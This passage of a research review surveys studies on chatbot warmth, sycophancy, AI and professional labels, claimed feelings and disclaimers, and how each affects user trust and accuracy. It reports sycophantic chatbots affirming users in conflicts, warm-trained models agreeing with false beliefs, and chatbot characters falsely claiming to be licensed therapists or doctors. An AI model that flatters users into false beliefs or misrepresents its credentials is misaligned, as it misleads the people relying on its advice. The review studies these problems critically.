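Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot, which always began with a balanced overview. It then adopted the user's view for half the participants and kept presenting both sides for the rest. Within each group, half got a chatbot told to be warm and complimentary, and half got a neutral one. All versions drew on the same collection of facts, but the agreeing chatbot used only those that suited the user's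 view. The table shows how authentic people found the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Without praise | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when it didn't. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but neither effect is clear on its own, since the published standard errors imply *p*-values of roughly 0.09 with praise and 0.19 without.

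Sun and Wang write in their abstract that praise combined with agreement reduced trust, while agreement without praise increased it. The evidence is indirect. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and the researchers used this link to estimate how praise and agreement affected trust. For trust in the chatbot's competence, the interval for the combined effect is −0.37 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. People also barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Most people already find an ordinary language model friendly, as with Yazan's "neutral" chatbot.

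*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives a more direct comparison by varying whether a chatbot sided with people in a conflict and whether it wrote in a human-like style. In a plain style, sycophantic answers raised trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.55 points. The human-like style raised moral trust by 0.44 points without any sycophancy, and adding sycophancy brought almost no further gain.

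But the style made little difference to what people concluded about their conflict. Sycophantic answers raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points in a plain style and 2.0 in a human-like one, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.4 and 1.5 points respectively. So a chatbot's flattery can convince users that they were right even when it doesn't make them trust the chatbot more. Similarly, the flattery warnings in the earlier experiment lowered trust without detectably changing how far people thought they were in the right.

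Users also seem to distinguish between kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into obsequiousness, excitement and uncritical agreement. People who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less (correlations of about −0.3), while those who found it excited trusted it more (about 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost uncorrelated with trust. These are only correlations, but they are worrying because uncritical agreement is the kind most likely to leave a user with a false belief.

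### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

The experiments so far measured how people respond to a warm chatbot, but warmth may also change how good its answers are. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without human users. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and facts. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

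The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. That average is for plain questions and is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

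The gap between warm and original models changed with what the user added to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Sadness made the errors worse, which is unfortunate because people in distress may be the most drawn to a warm chatbot.

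Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so the training had not made them generally less capable. Most convincingly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the extra errors. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, but warmth is the most likely cause.

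It is less clear how far this applies to products. When the researchers put the same warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models, the losses were smaller and less consistent. This matters because most of the experiments on users created personality with prompts. All five models are also well behind the current leading ones, and companies may train for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but they did not test this.

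If warmth does reduce accuracy and also makes users more likely to accept wrong answers, the two effects together would produce more false beliefs than either would alone. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a user accepts half of the wrong answers, ending up with 10 false beliefs. A warm version with an error rate 7.4 points higher would get about 27 wrong, leaving her with about 14 false beliefs if she still accepted half. If she accepted 67%, as the estimate from Yazan and colleagues implies, she would have about 18. This is only an illustration, because the 7.4 points and the 67% come from different models and questions, and the 67% is very uncertain. Nobody seems to have given people a model trained for warmth and measured both its errors and how many of them they believed.

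## What a chatbot says about itself

Besides having a warm manner, a chatbot can make true or false statements about itself. It might say that it is an AI, that it is a licensed therapist, that it feels sorry for the user, or that it could be wrong. A statement that raises trust may help users if it is true and harm them if it is false.

### Human or AI

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested how people judge medical advice when they think an AI wrote it. The 1,050 participants read four short exchanges, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. Everyone read the same text, but one group was told it came from a physician, another was told it came from an AI, and a third was correctly told it came from both.

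Readers found the "AI" advice less empathetic than the "physician" advice (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28), but just as easy to understand. A label naming both a physician and AI lowered the empathy and reliability ratings by about as much as the AI label did. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a US survey experiment, in which people reported less trust when physicians' profiles mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis.

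In a second experiment with 1,230 people in Britain, readers were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought an AI was involved (*d* of at least 0.31). But when Reis and colleagues offered them a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers, 18.5% saved the AI's link and 19.3% saved the physician's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +6 percentage points. Saving a link takes little effort and may only show curiosity, so this is weak evidence about whether people would follow an AI's advice. The willingness ratings are only slightly stronger evidence, because the patients were imaginary.

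The "human" in these experiments was also a doctor, so the AI label could have lowered ratings because an AI has no medical licence. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) largely rules this out for empathy. In its nine studies, 6,282 people saw AI-written replies to emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply, supposedly from an AI or from another participant with no special qualifications. They found the reply more empathetic when they thought a person had written it (*d* = 0.34). *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project using a newer model, found a *d* of 0.47. With 272 people, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the two results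 agree.

#### The text matters more than the label

These experiments kept the text the same, but in practice chatbots and people write different replies. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) varied both the real author and the stated one. Each of their 1,454 participants read a patient's question from an online forum and a reply by either ChatGPT or a physician. The label naming the reply's author was correct for some participants and false for others. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

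| | Label said chatbot | Label said physician |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy of the chatbot's replies | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Empathy of the physicians' replies | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Trust in the chatbot's replies | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Trust in the physicians' replies | 2.76 | 3.12 |

Participants trusted a reply 0.36 points more when it was labeled as a physician's and 0.82 points more when the chatbot had written it, and neither effect depended on the other. When the replies were labeled correctly, participants therefore still trusted the chatbot's more than the physician's, by 3.58 to 3.12.

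The comparison puts physicians at a disadvantage, since they were answering strangers on a forum. Trained coders, who did not know who wrote each reply, rated the physicians' replies as much more rushed than the chatbot's. Han and colleagues cite a review in which 13 pooled studies also favoured AI on perceived empathy, but those studies mostly used written exchanges and unvalidated measures, and the raters were often not the patients.

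The estimate for the label has a different weakness. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed an attention check, could not summarise the question or misremembered the stated author. That left 476 people who had seen the chatbot label and 978 who had seen the physician label. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers excluded about 62% of the chatbot group and 21% of the physician group. Perhaps many people didn't believe, or didn't notice, that a chatbot had written the reply. The remaining members of the two groups may therefore have differed in more than the label they saw.

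#### Choosing a human anyway

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between replies from humans and replies from AI. In three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each situation, they chose a reply from either a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI", and the labels were always true. In the fourth study, they chose who would reply to experiences from their own lives.

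People chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. The AI's advantage was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a 7-point scale when undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. It was only about 0.2 points when the human replies had been selected as especially good, including some by crisis responders, and about 0.3 points for people's own experiences.

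Choices and ratings can reasonably differ, although Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. People may want a reply from someone who has chosen to spend time on them, even if that person writes less well. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some of Rubin's participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get one from a chatbot immediately. The AI's replies also didn't reliably feel more authentic than good human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer.

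The preference was also far from universal. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose the human for most of their experiences and 26% chose the AI. In the other three studies, some people may have switched between decks out of curiosity, which would pull the average towards 50% and hide a stronger preference. All the human writers were strangers, so the studies can't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

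### Why labels often change nothing in a live chat

The AI label lowers ratings of written replies fairly consistently, but it often has no detectable effect in a live conversation. In *Understanding users’ responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024), 194 people complained about a food order to "Sara", a scripted assistant that apologised and offered a refund. Sara introduced itself to half of them as "a chatbot from Yummy to Eat" and left out the words "a chatbot" for the rest. The disclosure made no significant difference to how human-like or friendly people found Sara, or to their sense of dealing with a social being. The study did not measure trust.

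The disclosure told most people what they already thought. Without it, 67% thought that Sara was not human and 27% thought it was. With it, 14% still thought Sara was human. In interviews before the experiment, people said that they had recognised the chatbot by its speed, its repeated questions and its lack of typing errors. Only 24% of those who saw the disclosure remembered it afterwards, while 55% of those who saw an introduction without it remembered that introduction.

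By a rough calculation, the disclosure should lower ratings only slightly. It reduced the share of people who took Sara for a human by about 13 percentage points. If believing that Sara is human raises a person's ratings by a *d* of 0.3, as in the experiments with written replies, the disclosure would lower the group's average rating by only about 0.04. A study of this size has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, ten times as large.

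Experiments with written replies compare people who think a human wrote the text with people who think an AI did. In live experiments, both groups usually know they are talking to an AI, and only one has also read a label. This explains why the labels in two larger experiments, on flattery and on political persuasion, had no detectable effect.

The conversation may also matter more to users than the label, because they can judge a partner by how it responds. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment that varied whether people believed their partner in a live conversation was an AI or a human. People who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited emotionally in both cases. The people in van der Goot's interviews similarly cared more about the refund than about who had given it, and one said, "She still helped me,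 even though it's a machine."

Labels can still matter in a live conversation if people would otherwise mistake the bot for a human or if they have a lot at stake. In a field experiment on sales calls, purchases fell sharply when the voice identified itself as a bot. Van der Goot and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which disclosure reduced trust in chatbots for critical services but not for less critical ones. When the chatbot failed to solve the customer's problem, disclosure raised trust, perhaps because people are more forgiving of a machine's mistakes than a person's.

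An AI label is therefore likely to have the most effect on text that readers would otherwise attribute to a person, such as a message from their doctor. This gives clinics a reason not to disclose that AI drafted a message, since patients may like the message less if they know. Han and colleagues argue that such findings don't justify concealment. A patient who thinks her doctor wrote a message will assume that the doctor has considered her case and will answer for the advice. If neither is true, she has good reason to want to know.

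### Professional titles

A chatbot can call itself a nurse or a therapist as well as an AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested whether such a title adds credibility. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read conversations about eating eggs on a low-cholesterol diet, chest discomfort, and egg freezing. The advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose tool not built for clinical use.

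| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the conversations about diet and chest discomfort. The human nurse scored about half a standard deviation higher than the AI nurse on competence (*d* = 0.58) and benevolence (*d* = 0.50). The AI nurse had no advantage over ChatGPT. For credibility, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 0.2 points in ChatGPT's favour to 0.05 in the AI nurse's favour, so the title and medical training together can have added little, if any, credibility. ChatGPT's fame may have made up for its lack of a title. To test the title alone, the researchers would have needed to compare the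 AI nurse with an equally unknown chatbot that had the same training.

The content of the advice affected its credibility about as much as its source did. Half the participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice 0.20 points less credible for the low-risk question about diet and 0.48 points less credible for chest discomfort. People may therefore distrust a chatbot most when it correctly tells them something unexpected about a serious problem.

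The title did seem to appeal to people who were sceptical of medicine. Landrum's team measured this scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08). The analysis was exploratory and the correlation is weak. If it held up, it would be a concern, because these people are the most likely to use an AI nurse instead of a human one.

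Scientists have a similar advantage to nurses. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 1,059 people in Germany read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot or a "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants found the professor more trustworthy (*d* = 0.5) and the professor's information more credible (*d* = 0.3). The researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that people consider machines more objective than humans, but participants also found the professor more objective.

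#### Claims to hold a licence

A chatbot that claims to be a licensed doctor could gain more trust than an "AI nurse" that is openly an AI, because users who believe the claim think they are getting advice from a human professional. The experiments with nurses, physicians and scientists suggest that this belief could raise trust by a *d* of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This estimate is only an extrapolation, since participants in those experiments read finished texts and did not talk to a chatbot that made the claim itself. Users who have picked a "doctor" from a menu of invented characters may not believe the claim.

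The best-known disputes concern Character.AI, a platform on which people chat with customisable characters. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes some characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company that runs the platform. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a state court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. The state's Medical Practice Act prohibits practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, so it doesn't need evidence that the characters' claims affected anyone's trust.

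By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy proceedings, and a coalition of 40 attorneys general had called for any sale to include protections for users. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. Someone who confided in a "therapist" may have expected a therapist's confidentiality, but the company could now sell its data to a buyer who had made no promises to that user. The attorneys general also warn that a buyer could remove the company's voluntary limits on children's access.

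California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and deployers of AI from using words or design features that imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The law targets the belief that seems to matter most in the experiments, that a human professional is responsible for the answer. It doesn't address chatbots that give medical advice without claiming a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit over such advice, which alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Bad advice from a chatbot that is openly an AI may be a more common problem for users than false claims of a licence, since people in Landrum's study thought on average that patients should take ChatGPT's advice.

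### Claimed feelings and attributed minds

Chatbots often write sentences such as "I'm sorry to hear that" and "I understand that you are feeling anxious". The first expresses a feeling, while the second expresses only an understanding of the situation. The AI label seems to affect people's reactions to these two kinds of sentence differently. Rubin and colleagues found that it lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings of shared emotion and care, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). People apparently find it easier to believe that a machine has understood them than that it feels for them.

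This fits what users say in interviews. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed simulation. Its expressions of interest and care could still make people more comfortable telling it personal things, and some participants expected an empathetic chatbot to protect their privacy better. That expectation is poorly calibrated, because a chatbot's sympathy is no evidence of where a company stores its conversations. One participant felt less self-conscious because the chatbot had no real empathy, while another didn't want to discuss personal experiences with something that felt fake.

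*Self-disclosure*, in which a chatbot reveals something about "itself", goes further than sympathy. For *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position*, Tsumura and Yamada (2024) made short silent videos in which a robot introduced itself by text as a learning assistant. It then discussed one of six subjects: its opinions, hobbies, work, money, personality or body. For example, it described its love of learning or the pressures of its job. Finally, it called itself either the viewer's partner or competitor.

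Among the 564 people analysed, neither the subject nor the relationship had a significant effect on trust. The subject did affect how much empathy people felt for the robot, and the relationship affected how far they thought the robot could empathise with them. The robot disclosed something in every video, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure itself raises trust. Viewers also had no task, so they had nothing to lose by trusting a competitor. In a game for money, people sent much less to an AI that Samson and Zaleskiewicz described as an opponent.

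The effect of first-person wording is harder to isolate because researchers usually change it together with other human-like features. In an experiment on sycophancy, a human-like style raised trust in a chatbot's moral qualities, but such a style includes more than the word "I". Inie and colleagues found almost no overall effect on trust when they described products as "knowing" or "deciding" things, but the products did not speak in the first person.

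If such language leads users to conclude that a chatbot has a mind, their trust could rise or fall depending on what kind of mind they think it has. In a 2025 experiment by Clara Colombatto and colleagues, 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and could then revise their decisions after seeing its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it more capable of feeling and experience took less. These are correlations, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. If they did, their effects could partly cancel out, which might explain why the companion videos led viewers to attribute more feelings and more reasoning to language models without making them trust the answers more.

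Claims of feeling are therefore an odd way to win trust in factual advice. They may win more trust for a companion app, whose users want to feel that somebody cares, but they also risk leading those users to reveal more than they otherwise would.

### Admitting limits

A chatbot can also tell users not to trust it too much. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a *disclaimer*, which is the same for every answer. A sentence such as "I'm not sure about this date" is an *expression of uncertainty* about one answer.

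In another experiment, Greussing's team tested a disclaimer about training data. They showed 508 people in Germany a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the chatbot's perceived trustworthiness (*d* = 0.14) or on the credibility of its information (*d* = 0.12). Both confidence intervals extend to about 0.3, the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter, so the disclaimer could have had a small effect but is unlikely to have had a large one. It did make the chatbot seem slightly less objective (*d* = 0.2). People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings much better than the disclaimer did.

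Many participants overlooked or forgot the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had read. But excluding these participants made little difference to the results. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too general, and cite research in which specific warnings about false information worked better than general ones. They also cite an experiment in which people warned to doubt a robot newsreader's accuracy found its report less credible and were less inclined to act on it.

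Ibrahim and colleagues tested more specific warnings about flattery, which also made a chatbot seem slightly less objective (*d* = 0.11). The warnings made people a little less likely to say they would return to it (*d* = 0.15 for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one). The researchers suggest that people may accept that a bias exists but think it affects only others. They also suggest that a warning might give users a false sense of understanding the system, which could make them rely on it more.

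A disclaimer, like the bank's disclosure in the fund experiment, does not help users tell good answers from bad ones, but an expression of uncertainty can.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer makes 80 correct decisions. If a disclaimer makes her reject 20 answers at random and choose the opposite, on average she rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and makes 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions. If the chatbot instead says that it is unsure about 20 answers, 12 of which are wrong, and she rejects only those 20, she makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. She rejects 20 answers in both cases, but in the second case most of them are wrong. If the chatbot picked the 20 answers at random, she would average 68 correct decisions, the same as with the disclaimer.

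People respond when a chatbot hedges. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person wording may be useful, perhaps because "I'm not sure" refers to the system's knowledge, while "it's not clear" could mean that experts disagree.

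Van der Goot and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a service chatbot. They trusted it less when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, but adding selected information about its expertise or its weaknesses reduced this loss. This suggests that companies can admit a chatbot's weaknesses without losing users' trust. Users may take such an admission as a sign of honesty, as they may with a bank's openness about its sales goal.

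## Whether laboratory effects carry over to products in use

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session, often on a researcher's survey page. Companies make similar statements about real products. Replika, a companion app that had about 2.5 million active users in 2024, advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares", according to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. That is a stated motive much like the one in the MIT experiment. But anyone who concludes from the experiments that such a slogan makes customers rely more on a product has to assume five things:

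1. Users notice the statement and believe it.
2. It still counts beside the brand, the news and users' own experience with chatbots.
3. Its effect outlasts the first session.
4. When ratings change, behaviour changes too.
5. Paid participants with little at stake respond as real users do.

A statement may affect users less in a product than in the laboratory, because some users may not notice it and its effect may fade. These reductions compound. If half of users notice a statement and its effect on them halves within a week, the average effect after that week is a quarter of the laboratory effect. Real conditions can also strengthen an effect, for example when users see a slogan every day.

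### Noticing and believing the statement

Participants can hardly avoid a priming statement. It usually fills a page they have to click through, and it comes from researchers with no product to sell. Even so, when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, about a fifth did not remember the disclosure by the end of the survey.

People take in less of a text when it looks like part of an ordinary product. Most customers in van der Goot's study didn't remember the chatbot's disclosure, and about half of the participants in Tang's study missed the "Sponsored" link.

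In the MIT experiment, the caring statement raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with the neutral one. If a quarter of a product's users took in such a statement, and it had no effect on the others, average trust would rise by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

It is harder to judge whether users believe what they are told about a chatbot. Participants in a study have little reason to think that a university is flattering its own chatbot, but customers know that the company wrote the slogan and may discount it as advertising. There seems to be no study of how many Replika users believe that it cares. The assumption that users believe what they are told is reasonable for a prominent, specific warning before a chat, but weak for a slogan or a line of small print.

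### Brand, news and past use

Experimenters often give their chatbots invented names, such as Theta or DiscoveryAI, so that participants know nothing about them beyond what they are told in the study. Users of a real product may have years of experience with it, and even in Greussing's experiment, existing attitudes had more influence than a disclaimer.

Records of real conversations suggest that users form habits quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated each request from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". Users kept bringing new tasks, but after about five sessions most had settled on two to four ways of asking. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later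 sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

"Priming" in the title refers to the influence of users' own early messages, not to a statement that someone showed them. It is unclear whether those messages had any influence, because a polite person will write "please" both early and later on, even if the early messages don't affect the later ones. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that allows for differences between users. But a user's early use of "please" and her general politeness are both fixed facts about her, so the model can't reliably separate them. They acknowledge that their data can't support causal claims.

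The most relevant finding concerns 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become very uniform, but with the new model it varied about as much as a beginner's. If people's ideas about a chatbot are also less settled after a switch, a statement of intentions might influence them more when a new model launches. However, these users chose when to switch, and the finding is about their wording rather than their trust.

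Whether laboratory effects on trust carry over to products in use is largely untested. The laboratory studies do not show how much a chatbot's stated intentions affect trust compared with its brand or the user's habits. To find out, researchers would have to show the same statement to randomly chosen new and long-standing users of one product, which nobody appears to have done.

### Effects after the first session

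Chen's team repeated their video experiment nine months later with new participants and got a similar result. This shows that the effect is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

The longer studies mostly examine how a chatbot talks. The effects of a friendly persona are more likely to last than those of a stated intention, because users encounter the persona in every reply but may read a statement of intentions once and forget it.

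#### Five days with a friendly chatbot

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, had 52 students in Singapore talk to ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes on five consecutive evenings. They also had the students write a journal for five evenings, and randomized which activity came first. Perceived empathy averaged 68 out of 100 after the week with ChatGPT and 52 after the week of journaling (*d* = 0.74). Trust was almost the same after both, at 3.30 and 3.25 out of 5 (*d* = 0.08), and the interval around that difference excludes values much larger than *d* = 0.3.

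The abstract says that perceived empathy increased, but the researchers took no measurements before the study began, so they can only say that it was higher after chatting than after journaling. No group used ChatGPT without the friendly instructions, so the difference could come simply from using a chatbot. Still, the split between the empathy and trust ratings is familiar. Warm conversation can persuade people that a chatbot understands them without persuading them that its answers are reliable, which several of the trust questions covered.

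#### Four waves of a survey

For *Tool or Social Actor?* (2026), Stefanie Klein and Sonja Utz followed people who already used conversational AI through four survey waves, with 618 participants in the first and 485 in the last. They asked participants whether they saw the AI as a tool or a social actor and how credible they found it.

Within a single wave, how people saw the AI and how credible they found it were linked through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent they thought it was. This link could arise simply because some people are more enthusiastic about AI than others, so Klein and Utz also compared each person with their own average over time. If a changed view of the AI affects its credibility through enjoyment, a shift in someone's view should be followed by a change in enjoyment and then in credibility. The data did not show this pattern. The effect may still exist,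 since views might change too little between waves or too quickly for the survey to detect. But the study provides no evidence that teaching someone to see a chatbot as a social actor would have a lasting effect on its credibility.

#### Two four-week trials

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, including Pataranutaporn and Maes from the stated-motive experiment, ran a larger trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The voices differed in persona as well as sound, because the researchers instructed the neutral voice to be professional and the engaging voice to be emotionally expressive.

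People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice ended the month about 0.1 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a 5-point scale, than people who used text. This adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Text was also the warmest of the three by one measure, with software classifying 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

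The trial provides little evidence about trust. Fang and colleagues measured it only at the end and reported how it related to other outcomes, not how it differed between the assigned groups. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but dependence could have led to trust as easily as trust led to dependence.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a persona's effects change over time. In this four-week trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm and personal, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal calculations. This pattern, called a *steering vector*, let them set the strength of the persona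 more precisely than written instructions would.

At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more. Other differences behaved differently:

| Average difference, warm minus cold (0–100) | Size | Change over the month |
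|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Shrank |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No detectable change |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 | No detectable change |

A single session can therefore overstate one effect of a persona and understate another. The persona made no detectable difference at any point to ratings of helpfulness, the rating closest to a judgement of ability. The moderately warm version did best on most measures, which supports the similar but weaker result in *Vibe Check*. However, the trial did not measure trust directly.

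*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes earlier work by Croes and Antheunis, in which a chatbot became less socially attractive to people over seven conversations in three weeks.

Some effects of an enacted persona clearly last a month. There seems to be no evidence on whether a statement that users read once still affects them after the first session.

### Ratings and behaviour

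Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants' feelings about a chatbot corresponded to their behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who did not say goodbye (66 out of 100, compared with 36). The warm versions caused more sadness than the cold ones but did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average. The moderately warm version received the most goodbyes, but many people said goodbye to the coldest one too.

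People who rate a chatbot highly often behave differently from people who don't, but a persona that changes the rating doesn't necessarily change the behaviour. Trust and donations followed this pattern with the fundraising chatbot Alex.

Warmth had a small effect (2.7 points) on what Kirk and colleagues call reliance, which covers acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than people assigned to political ones, and that gap widened over the month. But reliance here is a questionnaire score, and it doesn't separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

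In the book and fund experiments, which observed real choices, disclosures did not clearly protect participants. Among dermatologists, trust was only weakly correlated with taking advice. These results make the step from ratings to behaviour the least secure of the five steps, so a change in a trust score is a poor substitute for an observed change in reliance.

### Paid participants and real customers

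The best-known field experiment on chatbot disclosure found a very large effect, even though the participants had something to lose. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a news release from the publisher, INFORMS. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient human staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

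Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The effect was weaker when the bot identified itself late in the conversation, and among customers who had experience with AI. The weaker effect among experienced customers suggests that past use reduces the influence of what a bot says about itself.

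The calls used older technology and followed a tight script, years before anyone could hold an open-ended conversation with a language model. More people now have the experience with AI that softened the effect. The disclosure also concerned being a machine, which users of a chat window usually know already, rather than motives or aims. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that an AI label on ChatGPT would cut its use by 80%. But Luo and colleagues show that a short statement can change real customers' purchases if it is impossible to miss and tells them something they didn't know.

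#### A newer field test

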